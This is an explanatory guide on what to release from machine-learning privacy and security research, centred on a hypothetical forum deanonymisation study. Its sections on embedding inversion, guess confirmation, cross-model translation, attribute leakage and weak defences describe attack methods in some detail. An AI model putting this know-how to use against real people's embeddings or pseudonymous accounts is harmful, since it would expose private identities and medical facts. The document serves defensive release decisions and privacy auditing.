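# Deciding what to release from machine-learning security and privacy research: embeddings, data, code and attack tools that could be misused

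## Background: why researchers withhold some of their results, and where the norms come from

Researchers who study attacks on machine-learning systems or on people's privacy often finish a project with material that would help an attacker about as much as it would help a colleague. Suppose a team has shown that a language model can link anonymous forum accounts to named professional profiles. This is an example of deanonymisation, which means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous account to a person or to another account of the same person. The team has working code, a dataset of real profiles whose owners do not know about the study, and embeddings of those profiles. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model computes from an item such as a text or image, so that similar items get similar vectors. The paper's reviewers want the code, the dataset and the embeddings because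 they cannot check the main claim without them.

Research that exposes a weakness in a machine-learning system is dual use, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A stalker could find people with the same code that a reviewer uses to confirm the weakness. The researchers could release everything, only the code, or nothing, or they could lend the data to people they have vetted. The norms for this decision come mostly from computer security and research ethics, and machine-learning researchers began to debate them in earnest only around 2018.

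### What the artefacts are for

An artefact is anything a study produces besides the text of the paper. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, similarly defines it as a digital object that the authors created for the study or that the experiment generated (quoted in Beyer and Winter, 2025, a tutorial for software researchers). In machine learning, artefacts are mostly code, data, saved models, documentation and a specification of the software environment, as listed in *ReproBridge* (2026), a paper on making published experiments easier to re-run. Attack research also produces prompts and logs.

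Each kind of material lets others check something different. Code shows whether the experiment matched the paper's description, which sometimes it did not quite do. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) lists mistakes that no reader could see in a paper, such as training on the test data, and processing tricks that raise the reported score but are left out of the public code. A trained model, with the code to run it, lets others confirm the scores but shows very little about how it was trained or on what. Data let them repeat the test on the same examples, and embeddings let them repeat a matching step without computing the vectors again. Logs link the reported numbers to a real run. Result files with a scoring script take even less time to check. Five experienced reviewers needed about five minutes for a short script and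 45 minutes to an hour for a longer one. Hicsonmez and colleagues favour logs partly because they hardly raise privacy problems. That is true of learning curves, but in the forum study a log of every attempted match would contain the accounts.

This section uses "reproducibility" in the narrow sense defined in ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). An independent group reproduces a result when it gets the same result using the authors' artefacts, and replicates it when it does so using artefacts it developed entirely by itself. ACM swapped the two terms that year to match usage in other sciences, so older computing papers may use them the other way round, and many machine-learning authors still write "reproduce" for both.

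Hicsonmez and colleagues report that Raff tried to rebuild 255 papers without consulting the authors' code and succeeded with 63.5% of them, counting a success when at least three quarters of a paper's claims held up. With help from the original authors, the rate rose to 85%. *RECLAIM* (2026) tested AI agents on the same kind of work. The strongest agent got matching results for 41% of papers whose authors had released code, data and weights (a model's learned parameters), for 27% where it had to train the model first, and for 12% where there was no code; another agent reached 15% in that last group. These are three different sets of papers, so part of the drop may come from harder papers rather than missing files, and the best public models are stronger than the agents tested. Even so, missing code seems to make results much harder to reproduce, for reviewers and attackers alike.

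Checking published results matters in security work because other people build defences on them. In *Forging Tree-Ring* (2026), Hwang and colleagues retested Tree-Ring, a hidden watermark for AI-generated images, and closely matched the original detection scores on unaltered images. On rotated images, however, they measured an AUC of 0.463, compared with 0.935 in the original paper (1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing). A platform that relied on the original figure would have had no working detector for rotated images.

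Authors withhold artefacts for many mundane reasons, such as the code being untidy or the intern who wrote it having left. Hicsonmez and colleagues reject both of these reasons. They are also sceptical of companies that withhold code for legal or security reasons. They argue that withholding code gains the company only a little time if the paper contains enough for others to rebuild the work, and that a paper without that detail has little scientific value. Elsewhere they accept that privacy or security sometimes rules out release, and suggest checks of logs and scores as a second-best option. Their argument also applies to attack research, with the important difference that even a short delay may give defenders the time they need.

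### Secrecy, full disclosure and coordinated disclosure

Locksmiths argued in the nineteenth century about whether to publish flaws in locks, and computer security researchers later had the same argument about flaws in software. Three positions emerged.

Under secrecy, those who know about a flaw keep it to themselves. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* lists motives that include trade secrets, fear of bad press, and the hope that attackers will not discover what nobody mentions. It is part of a guide from CERT/CC, a centre that mediates between people who find flaws and the vendors who have to fix them. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything, typically with working exploit code and sometimes before the vendor has heard of the problem. Other researchers can then reproduce and confirm the flaw, which a vaguer account may not allow.

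Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public, usually with an agreed publication date. According to CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, the researcher and vendor then typically publish only a partial account. This partial disclosure tells users enough to protect themselves but withholds exploit code or other technical details long enough for the vendor to develop and distribute a fix. So security researchers were already publishing findings while withholding the means to exploit them long before anyone proposed this for machine learning, though they did it as a temporary measure while a fix was being prepared.

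In 2001 Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, called the publication of flaws "information anarchy" and argued that everyone would be safer if researchers kept the details to themselves and stopped arming hackers. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist who reported Culp's argument in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001), disagreed. In a later essay, *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), he rejected two assumptions behind secrecy: that hackers cannot find flaws on their own, and that companies will spend money fixing flaws nobody knows about. He argued against the second on the grounds that a flaw harms users much more than the vendor, so the vendor treats it as a publicity problem and acts when the publicity gets bad.

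According to Schneier, researchers first reported flaws privately, and vendors ignored them or threatened to sue. When researchers then announced flaws without giving details, vendors called the flaws theoretical. Vendors started to fix flaws only after researchers published complete details. Coordinated disclosure (then called "responsible disclosure") grew out of that, and Schneier thinks it is a good arrangement only as long as vendors still face the threat of full publication.

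Quantitative evidence supports the part about vendors. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that at any given moment, a vendor that had not yet patched a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw had been disclosed. This finding does not show how many attacks disclosure made possible before the patch arrived, which is what Culp's argument depends on.

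The field mostly settled between immediate disclosure and secrecy. CERT/CC cites research showing that neither telling everyone immediately nor telling nobody is best for society, and regards coordination as a reasonable balance. It also observes that adversaries can find a flaw whatever the researcher does, but that many flaws may never be exploited. Secrecy survived as a short delay before disclosure, but it lost most of its credibility as a defence because defenders cannot verify that attackers don't know about a flaw, and because secrecy removes the pressure to fix it.

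### The Menlo Report

Disclosure rules concern the finder, the vendor and the vendor's customers. They do much less for the people whose records are in a researcher's dataset. The main document for those people is *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich and Kenneally, 2012), which sets out ethical principles for research on information and communication technology. The US Department of Homeland Security funded the working group behind the report. The group took three principles from the Belmont Report, the 1979 guide to ethics in biomedical and behavioural research, and added a fourth.

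Respect for Persons means that people take part voluntarily and with informed consent, and it also covers people whom the research affects but does not target. Beneficence means doing no harm, maximizing probable benefits, minimizing probable harms, and assessing both systematically. Justice concerns who bears the burdens, who gets the benefits, and whether subjects are selected fairly. The added principle, Respect for Law and Public Interest, covers legal due diligence, transparency in methods and results, and accountability.

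The framework also changes when research needs ethical review. Ethics boards traditionally ask whether a project involves human subjects, and a computer scientist working with a file of scraped profiles can sincerely answer no. *The Menlo Report* replaces that question with whether the research could harm humans, as the forum study plainly could.

Dittrich and Kenneally list malicious actors among the stakeholders researchers must consider, and warn that published details can give them a "blueprint" for widespread harm. They say the balance of burdens and benefits changes over time, because attackers may exploit a new flaw faster than others can repair it. Researchers have a duty to bring risks to light themselves and should not leave this to outside reviewers or an ethics board. They must also protect records that identify people for as long as the records exist, and should destroy the risky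 data once the project and any retention period needed for reproducibility have ended.

This creates a tension within the framework, because transparency is a reason to publish the data and Beneficence may be a reason to restrict access to them. Dittrich and Kenneally base the terms of release on Beneficence, saying that data should be available for legitimate research, subject to controls on use and disclosure that vary with the circumstances, but they do not specify the controls.

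### How the question reached machine learning

Machine-learning researchers had a stronger habit of openness than security researchers, and less practice at thinking about attackers. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) described AI as a dual-use technology. It recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers on misuse, and that researchers let the possibility of misuse influence their priorities and warn the relevant people when they can foresee harmful applications. It also recommended that the field adopt good practice from areas with more experience of dual use, especially computer security, and bring a wider range of experts into the discussion. Its proposals about publication were only ideas to investigate, including risk assessment before publication in technical areas of special concern, central licensing of access,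 and arrangements for sharing within limited groups.

The question became practical a year later, when OpenAI initially withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 and researchers argued publicly about whether this was caution or marketing. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) identified three kinds of belief on which the two camps differed. The first is about risks, including the risk that restriction concentrates power in a few rich laboratories. The second is about efficacy, or whether withholding something achieves anything if another group will soon build it anyway. The third is about future needs, since someone who expects much more dangerous systems soon has reason to practise restraint early, even on a harmless case.

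Whittlestone and Ovadya then broke the vague proposal to "rethink publication norms" into five questions:

1. What options are there for releasing research?
2. Under what circumstances should researchers use each of them?
3. What processes should govern the choice?
4. Who should take part in it?
5. Who should manage all this, and pay for it?

They split the options further into content (what to release), timing (when) and distribution (to whom). They also pointed out that researchers and laboratories often do not publish the models, data and code needed for straightforward replication, and often choose what to release for practical or commercial reasons. By this account, researchers already released their work selectively, and only citing misuse as the reason was new.

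An organisation can overstate a danger to justify keeping something for itself. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, called this the pretext problem. She proposed that researchers who withhold a system disclose what it can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can judge whether the reasons are credible. This is sensible, but it works less well where a convincing description of the danger would itself instruct an attacker.

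The Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, consulted researchers for about two years before publishing six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). The report recommends that individual researchers disclose more in their papers (the contribution and its motivation, the likely consequences, and the computing power used) and make discussion of consequences a normal part of research. Reporting computing power is also useful for security, because it indicates which attackers would have the resources to build the same thing. Research leaders should review consequences earlier in a project, when it is easier to change course, and should commend people who identify bad ones. Conferences and journals should extend peer review to whether authors have engaged seriously with consequences, and should set up a separate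 process for evaluating papers by risk. All six recommendations concern how people think about a release and who examines it, so a research team would still have to decide for itself which files to release.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Much of this advice comes from security, where coordinated disclosure assumes that somebody can fix the flaw. In machine learning, it is often unclear who that would be. The Partnership on AI gives the example of realistic fake video, which exploits a weakness in human vision that no company can fix. A general method for deanonymising people raises the same problem. One forum can make its pages harder to collect, but the method also works on whatever people have written elsewhere, including what they wrote ten years ago.

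Leaks of personal data are harder to repair than software flaws. A patch makes an exploit useless against every machine that installs it, which is why Schneier could accept some short-term harm in order to get flaws fixed. No patch can undo the release of a list linking pseudonyms to names. Crootof notes that researchers can always release something later but cannot take it back. She also warns against making that a rule, because a strict version would stop useful research along with the dangerous kind. The difference between leaks and flaws is one of degree, since a company can sometimes retrain a model that leaks, and a website can close the interface that an attack depends on. Security procedures fit those cases well enough. For the profiles in the forum study, the nearest thing to a patch is the Menlo Report's instruction to destroy the records, which works only while the team holds the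 only copy of the dataset.

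## List the artefacts and establish what each one reveals, embeddings above all

Whoever decides on a release needs a list of every file the project produced, including those nobody thinks of as results, and an account of what an outsider could learn from each. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained models to recover texts from embeddings, and one model's draft reconstructions took up about 192 GB of disk. Those texts were public web passages, but a team that did the same with private messages would have a rough second copy of its dataset in a cache folder.

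| Artefact | What an outsider could recover | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Everything in the records, including clues to identity that remain after the names are gone | Look up a particular person, or run any attack on the records |
| Embeddings | Topics and personal attributes, often names, sometimes the exact text | Confirm a guess about the source, match records across datasets, disrupt a search system built on the same vectors |
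| Attack code | The method, including settings missing from the paper | Attack new targets, given data and computing power |
| Prompts | Working instructions for a language model | Repeat the attack with little skill, as long as the model complies |
| Trained attack models | Possibly fragments of the training data | Attack new targets immediately, with no training |
| Attack outputs and logs | The private facts or links that the attack produced | Use the results without running any attack |

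Raw data, embeddings and outputs mainly endanger the people in the study, while outsiders can use the code, prompts and trained models against anyone else.

One artefact can also reveal what is in another, so a team that withholds its scripts but publishes detailed outputs may still disclose most of its settings. When Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, tried to repeat an earlier attack, they found no scripts for most of the experiments, so they inferred the likely settings from output files and logs in the public repository.

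### Why embeddings pass for anonymous data

An embedding contains no readable words, so people often treat it as a safe substitute for the text. *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?*, a 2024 essay by Jack Morris in The Gradient, describes an engineer who sends customers' documents to an outside database only as vectors and so believes that no text has left the company.

The easiest attack on such vectors is to test a guess at the source text. Anyone who can run the same embedding model can embed the guessed text and compare the two vectors. If they match, the guess is almost certainly right. In the forum study, a stalker with copies of a thousand public profiles could quickly find out which of them were in the dataset. Researchers use the same comparison as the search step in deanonymisation.

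### Inversion as a search

Embedding inversion, which means reconstructing an item from its embedding, removes the need for a list of suspects. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, treated it as a search. Write φ for the embedding model and e for the vector the attacker holds. Cosine similarity, written cos, is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The attacker wants

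$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x \cos(\phi(x), e),$$

which is the text x, out of all possible texts, whose own embedding is most similar to e.

An attacker cannot try every possible text, because 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 32,000 allow about 10^144 combinations. Morris and colleagues therefore trained two models to guide the search, in a method they named vec2text. The first model generates a guess from the vector. The program embeds that guess and compares the result with the target vector. The second model, the corrector, uses both vectors, their difference and the guessed text to generate a better guess. The attacker can repeat this correction for any number of rounds. A stronger version uses beam search, which keeps several candidates in each round and carries forward those closest to the target.

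The worked example is a Wikipedia sentence about a German glass artist. The first guess had the right name, month and country, but the wrong day, year and town. Its similarity score was 0.85. The second guess had the right year and profession, the third differed from the original by one comma, and the fourth matched it exactly.

Most of the exact recovery comes from re-embedding each guess. After 50 rounds without beam search, a corrector that was given the embedding of each guess recovered 52% of texts exactly, compared with 4.2% for one trained without that feedback.

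### What the capacity of a vector proves

An embedding has enough room to store a sentence many times over. One made of 768 numbers, each stored in 32 bits, holds 768 × 32 = 24,576 bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15 bits, so a 32-token sentence takes about 480 bits, about a fiftieth of the space.

This calculation shows that an embedding could hold the text, but not that the text can be recovered. Embedding models are trained to place similar texts close together, which does not require preserving the wording. Their layers also discard information. For example, The Gradient describes a common operation that sets every negative number to zero. Two texts could end up with the same vector, and then no method could tell which was the source, although Morris and colleagues saw no sign of this in their experiments. A vector might also preserve the wording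 without anyone knowing how to extract it. By the same arithmetic, 768 numbers could hold about 1,600 tokens, but Vec2text exactly recovered only 8% of passages of about 81 tokens, from vectors with twice as many numbers.

A small vector may also be unsafe. The 480-bit figure is calculated as if every string of tokens were equally likely, but most are gibberish, so a real sentence needs fewer bits. Picking one person out of a million candidates takes only 20 bits.

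### How much text attackers have recovered

In the best-known result, from 2023, Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly from embeddings made with GTR-base, an open model. They trained their attack on five million passages from the same source and ran 50 rounds of correction with beam search. Without beam search they recovered 40.6%, and without any correction they recovered none. For ada-002, then one of OpenAI's leading embedding models, they recovered 60.9% of 32-token texts and 8% of longer ones, though even the longer reconstructions contained most of the right words.

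Morris and colleagues also tried to reconstruct clinical notes from their embeddings. The notes were cut to 32 tokens and contained fake patient names that other researchers had inserted. The attack recovered only 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names. An exact-match rate can therefore badly understate the harm to patients, for whom a leaked name matters much more than correct punctuation.

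Seputis and Langerak repeated this work and got 94% where the original had 92%, but 4.8% where it had 60.9%. The most likely reason for the drop is that they had to use an OpenAI inverter made for longer texts, because Morris and colleagues had not published the one they trained on 32-token texts. The 60.9% may well be correct, but outsiders could not confirm it from the published files. Seputis and Langerak also tried the published inverter on leaked passwords, though it had not been trained specifically to recover them. It recovered 36% of the easy ones, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones.

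In November 2026 Elaasar and Lopes extended the evidence to two newer commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They tested 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories, with at most five rounds of correction and no beam search. The percentages of exact matches, ignoring capitalisation and surrounding spaces, were as follows.

| Category | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
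|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short code snippets | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The 47.4% figure is for health-related questions and requests to a chatbot, not medical records. These texts were selected by keywords such as "symptom" and "vaccine", and many may share the same stock phrasing. Elaasar and Lopes did not run the attack with shuffled vectors or with no vector at all, so they cannot tell how much the embedding contributed and how much the model could guess from ordinary English. It seems very unlikely that guessing alone would reproduce nearly half of 800 sentences, but it could explain part of the gap between categories. They trained each model once, report no margins of error, and did not count how many names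 or numbers they recovered.

An attacker could recover more text than this test did. For GTR-base and short Wikipedia text, the exact-match rate was 92% in 2023 and 9% here. The inverters had different training data, and the later test allowed a tenth of the rounds and no beam search. A real attacker has no reason to stop after five rounds, so a low score from such a limited test is weak evidence of safety.

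### How little access an attacker needs

To use Vec2text, an attacker needs millions of texts paired with their vectors for training, and has to query the embedding model in every round. Later attacks have relaxed these requirements, so a research team's vectors may not be safe even if it used an obscure model or kept its own model private.

*ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) reduced the number of leaked text-vector pairs an attacker needs. Chen and colleagues first used public data to train a generator that turns their own model's vectors into text. They then needed leaked pairs only to fit a linear map from the victim's vectors to their own. With 1,000 pairs, reconstructions from six embedding models scored between 38 and 46 on Rouge-L, a measure from 0 to 100 of how many words match in the right order. They call a single pair sufficient for a partially successful attack, which seems generous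 because one pair scored about 10 and random vectors scored 7. The result for 1,000 pairs is the one that matters for a release, because a dataset that includes both text and vectors for its public records, but only vectors for its private ones, supplies the pairs this attack needs.

Other methods relax different requirements. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), an overview of the field, describes Kim and colleagues' Zero2Text, which needs no leaked pairs or training but does query the embedding model. The method in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) reconstructs text without re-embedding each guess, so a provider could not stop it by blocking suspicious streams of queries. Releasing a vector for every token, as some projects do, is no safer than releasing one per document. *ctELM* (2026), a paper on embeddings of clinical trials, notes that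 Kugler and colleagues recovered text from the token-level vectors of BERT, an older language model.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method that translates vectors from an unknown model into the space of a known one, where existing inversion methods work. It needs neither paired data nor access to the unknown model. Different models put texts in different places but keep roughly the same pattern of distances between them, and vec2vec uses that pattern to align the two spaces. Similarly, someone could line up two maps of a country by the shape of its coast, even if one map were rotated and had no place names. Vec2vec learns a translation whose output resembles genuine vectors from the known model, preserves the distances, and returns to its starting point when translated back.

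Jha and colleagues extracted some information from up to 80% of 50 corporate emails using the best pairs of models. A language model judged whether each reconstruction revealed anything about the email, a much looser standard than an exact match. Successful reconstructions typically revealed a topic, a first name, or that an expense report was awaiting approval.

The attack needs many vectors. In one test with 10,000 vectors from the unknown model, only 1% of translations landed closest to the correct target out of 8,192. With 50,000 vectors, 81% did. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) achieved similar or better alignment with a purely linear translation, using 60,000 vectors and an ordinary processor. This kind of attack is therefore unlikely to work on a release of a few hundred vectors, but concealing the model's name is weak protection for a release of 50,000.

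Publishing a table of similarities between records instead of the vectors gives little protection. A full table of cosine similarities determines the vectors' directions up to a rotation or reflection, and Dar's method searches for that kind of transformation.

Released vectors can also help an attacker disrupt search systems. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) reports an attack on three public collections of precomputed vectors. An outsider who downloads a collection can construct entries that disrupt searches once added to the database. The success rate exceeded 93% on all three collections, and the attacker did not need to run an embedding model. The risk arises where a working search system uses the same vectors and accepts entries from strangers.

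### Releasing the code but not the trained inverter

Inversion research produces an attack tool, the trained inverter. Elaasar and Lopes released their training and evaluation code but withheld the trained models, saying they did not want to provide tools for attacking deployed systems. Morris and colleagues had already published several trained inverters, and Xiao offers code and a public live demonstration.

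For text-embedding-3-small, Elaasar and Lopes needed about 13 hours to train the first model and 48 to train the corrector, on five professional graphics cards. A competent attacker with similar hardware could therefore rebuild the inverter from the released code in under three days. The restriction does more to stop someone who can only download and run a finished model. A reviewer who wants to check the 47.4% would also need those three days, although the training recipe is complete enough to try.

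### Leakage without reconstruction

Attribute leakage means that a vector reveals a single fact about a person, such as an illness or a past treatment, without anyone reconstructing the source text. Such a fact is often all an attacker wants. An attacker who knows it for some of the records can train an ordinary classifier on their vectors and apply it to the rest. Jha and colleagues inferred diseases from the vectors of patient records even though they treated the model that produced them as unknown. They first translated the vectors into those of a second model. For one pair of models, the ten best-matching disease descriptions included a correct one for 36% of records, compared with 13% without the translation.

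*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a realistic release in which a hospital shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can train models to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The embeddings also show whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. An attacker could be another hospital in the project that knows which of its own patients had tubes.

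Part of this inference is unavoidable. Doctors use chest tubes to treat collapsed lungs, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can already make a good guess about whether the patient has a tube, which He and colleagues call imputation. In their 19,237 X-rays, the diagnosis alone predicted the tube with an AUROC of 0.886 (the same scale as the AUC above, so 0.5 is guessing). The vectors add conditional leakage, the ability to tell patients with tubes from patients without them when both have the same diagnosis. It reached 0.870 on the original vectors.

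### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to add random noise to every vector. In tests by Morris and colleagues, a small amount of noise reduced search quality by about 2% and cut the reconstruction score to 13% of its original value. Seputis and Langerak found the same general pattern and also tested quantisation, which rounds each number to 8 bits. On one collection of arguments, quantisation cut the reconstruction score from 59 to 19 without affecting search. On short questions from Quora, the score fell only from 36 to 27. Rounding is attractive because it needs no tuning, but the 768 rounded numbers can still hold more than 6,000 bits.

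These results probably overstate how well the defences work, because the inverters were trained on clean vectors and an attacker who knows about the noise can train on noisy ones. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that this could help the attack, and warn that a poor reconstruction may still reveal the general area of a patient's treatment. Chen and colleagues tested several established defences against their own attack and found none effective. Relying on noise alone would be unwise for a permanent public release.

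A second approach tries to erase a chosen attribute. The standard method, LEACE, adjusts the vectors so that the groups with and without the attribute have the same average. No linear classifier can then use the attribute on the data that the custodian fitted the method to. He and colleagues show why this fails when the attribute is associated with the task. In their data, 88% of X-rays with a tube show a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without one. Take any linear score for detecting the condition, and let its average be g₁ for X-rays that show a collapsed lung and g₀ for the others. If the score reveals nothing about the tube beyond the diagnosis, its averages for the two tube groups differ by

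$$(0.88 - 0.11)(g_1 - g_0) = 0.77\,(g_1 - g_0).$$

LEACE forces this difference to zero. Either g₁ equals g₀, so the score cannot separate the two diagnoses on average, or the score must reveal something about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Task-conditional LEACE instead equalises the averages separately within each diagnosis.

| AUROC | Original vectors | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
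|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Inferring the tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE made the linear model much worse and still left most of the leakage. The alternative did much less damage but protected patients no better. Vectors treated with LEACE still passed two common audits. A linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5, which LEACE guarantees on the data used to fit it. An attacker without the diagnosis scored 0.804, below the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone would give, so the vectors appeared to add nothing. On photographs of faces, LEACE left between 91.5% and 97.3% of the conditional leakage, depending on the embedding model. A third method, which other researchers had proposed for medical embeddings, increased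 the leakage on the X-rays.

He and colleagues draw four recommendations for data custodians from this:

1. Audit conditionally. Test with nonlinear attackers among records that share the same task label, report each of these groups separately, and state how much the label alone gives away.
2. Estimate the cost before erasing. Their formula predicts from the original vectors how much a linear user will lose. On the X-rays it put the main part of the loss at 0.146, and the true figure was 0.128.
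3. Match the erasure to the authorised task. Where task and attribute are strongly associated, erase within each task label, with enough examples of every combination to do so reliably.
4. Treat linear guarantees as linear. If attackers may use neural networks, the custodian needs a nonlinear method or controls outside the vectors, such as access restrictions and data use agreements.

The X-ray evidence covers only one pair of attributes, and few patients had a tube without a collapsed lung, so the exact figures may not hold for other data. The conflict between erasing an attribute globally and keeping a useful linear signal applies more widely because it is a mathematical result.

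The last defence is to limit who can obtain the vectors, without altering them. The vectors remain fully useful to people with access, but fewer people can check the work independently. Limiting queries to the embedding model is a weaker measure. It would hamper vec2text, but vec2vec works without such queries, and a research team rarely controls a commercial provider's service.

### Vectors derived from restricted medical records

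Hospitals and repositories often share records under terms that may cover anything computed from them, including embeddings. PhysioNet, a repository for medical research data, has hosted embeddings of the MIMIC chest X-rays since 2023, which He and colleagues cite as an example of sharing embeddings in practice. PhysioNet's decision to host them does not give every user permission to post their own elsewhere. Before publishing embeddings, a team should read the terms attached to the source records and ask the repository in writing whether publication is allowed.

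Where the terms do not cover embeddings, the evidence on inversion supports a cautious default of restricting vectors at least as tightly as their source. Morris and colleagues recommend protecting embeddings like raw text, and Elaasar and Lopes want access controls and retention periods to follow the source text. The practical solution is to deposit the vectors with the original records, where the same vetting (a form of managed access) already applies.

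### Tests to run before releasing vectors

A team can do most of the following in a few days, using the exact file it plans to release, with any rounding or noise already applied.

1. Ask whether the source could be public. An embedding cannot contain facts about a record that were not in the record. If the team could safely publish the texts themselves, the vectors add little risk to the people in them.
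2. Count what the release gives an attacker: the number of vectors, whether each covers a document or a token, who can run the embedding model, and how many of the source texts are already public. Tens of thousands of vectors make unpaired translation plausible, and a thousand public texts are enough for the attack by Chen and colleagues.
3. Try to confirm guesses. Embed a list of candidate texts that includes the true sources, and record how often the true source comes first. Repeat with slightly edited texts, since an attacker's copy may be older or newer.
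4. Run an inversion attack with many rounds and beam search, and retrain the inverter on protected vectors if there is a defence. Include the comparisons missing from Elaasar and Lopes: no vector, shuffled vectors, and simply returning the nearest known text. Count recovered names, places and numbers as well as exact matches.
5. Test for sensitive attributes with a neural network as well as a linear model, among records that share the same task label.
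6. Repeat the paper's main experiment on the protected vectors. If the result no longer holds, the release will not help reviewers, and the team has taken on the remaining risk for nothing.

A bad result in the third, fourth or fifth test is a sound reason to withhold the vectors or restrict access. A good result is weaker evidence for release, because it covers only the attacks the team tried, and better ones will appear while the public still has the file. For the forum study, the third test would probably be decisive, because the professional profiles are on the open web and anyone could embed them to find out whose profiles were in the dataset.

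## Weigh whether release would help attackers more than defenders

Whether to release a file depends on whether it would help attackers more than defenders, as well as on what it reveals. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out the factors that determine which side gains more from a publication. They borrowed the idea of an offence-defence balance from international relations, where scholars apply it to weapons such as the machine gun.

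The comparison deliberately covers only intentional misuse and leaves out other benefits of openness, such as economic growth and scientific progress. So a team could conclude that releasing its code would make attacks slightly more common and still be right to release it.

### What attackers gain

Shevlane and Dafoe first consider whether attackers would get the knowledge even if the researchers published nothing, perhaps by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. They call this counterfactual possession. The more likely it is, the less harm publication does.

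Researchers often add that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe want to exclude this argument because every group could use it to excuse its own release. They think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. This is a good way to set a norm, but it is hard to follow for a team that knows a rival's code will appear next month. That team would inconvenience its reviewers by withholding its code, and would protect people for a month at most.

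The next factor is whether attackers can use the research. They have to find and understand it, and they may need data, money or skills that the release does not supply. Defensive research can also help attackers. Grover, a language model from the University of Washington, writes fake news so that researchers can study how to detect it. When the Grover team discarded the articles that its detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless the team retrained the detector on many of them. Anyone with a copy of the detector could filter articles in the same way.

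Publication therefore most helps attackers who are capable enough to use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves, a group Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this group depends on what is released. A new insight mostly helps strong attackers who had nearly worked it out. Code mostly helps weaker ones, because strong attackers can rebuild it from the paper. Trained models help people who cannot afford the training. In the forum study, withholding the code would do little to stop a competent data broker, but it might well stop a jealous former partner.

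Shevlane and Dafoe also recommend assessing the family of methods that a paper is likely to lead to, because later work may fix the flaws that make a first version seem harmless. Some people argued that GPT-2 was useless for propaganda because its output was hard to steer. Later models, including Grover, partly solved that problem by letting the user specify details such as an article's title.

### What defenders gain

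How much a release helps defenders also depends on whether they would have the knowledge without it and whether they can apply it. A warning about an obvious misuse that defenders already expect helps them little, while a paper that identifies one of a system's many hidden weaknesses helps them much more.

Whether a warning leads to protection also depends on how many more people will work on a fix, whether an effective fix is possible, and how easily it would spread. The table applies the whole framework to an ordinary software flaw and to the forum study. The software column mostly follows Shevlane and Dafoe, and the forum column is a rough judgement.

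| Factor | Flaw in one company's website | Method for linking forum accounts to names |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, since flaws are easier to find than scientific results | Skilled ones probably would, most stalkers would not |
| Could they use it? | Easily, with exploit code | Easily with the team's code, with difficulty from the paper alone |
| Would more people work on a fix? | Yes, starting with the company | Some researchers might, but nobody is responsible for it |
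| Does a fix exist? | Usually, within weeks | Only partial ones, such as limiting bulk collection of pages |
| Does the fix spread? | At once, to every visitor | Slowly, and hardly at all to old posts |

### Whether software is a good guide

In the GPT-2 dispute of 2019, advocates of openness borrowed heavily from computer security. Rowan Zellers, who worked on Grover, argued that malicious actors could easily build their own model and that defenders needed to know the attack. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, had criticised OpenAI's delay because he thought such models were harmless. When he released his own team's model, he accepted that they posed dangers and said this was a reason for more openness. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two master's students who published a replica of GPT-2, compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the usual wait of about a month before disclosing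 software flaws.

Shevlane and Dafoe reply that openness works for software because programmers can often fix a flaw completely within weeks and distribute the patch automatically. AI misuse tends to exploit ordinary social habits, which are harder to change. Criminals who faked a chief executive's voice by phone relied on people recognising each other by voice, a useful habit that nobody can update. A detector for fake voices might have to monitor calls, and it would sometimes flag real people.

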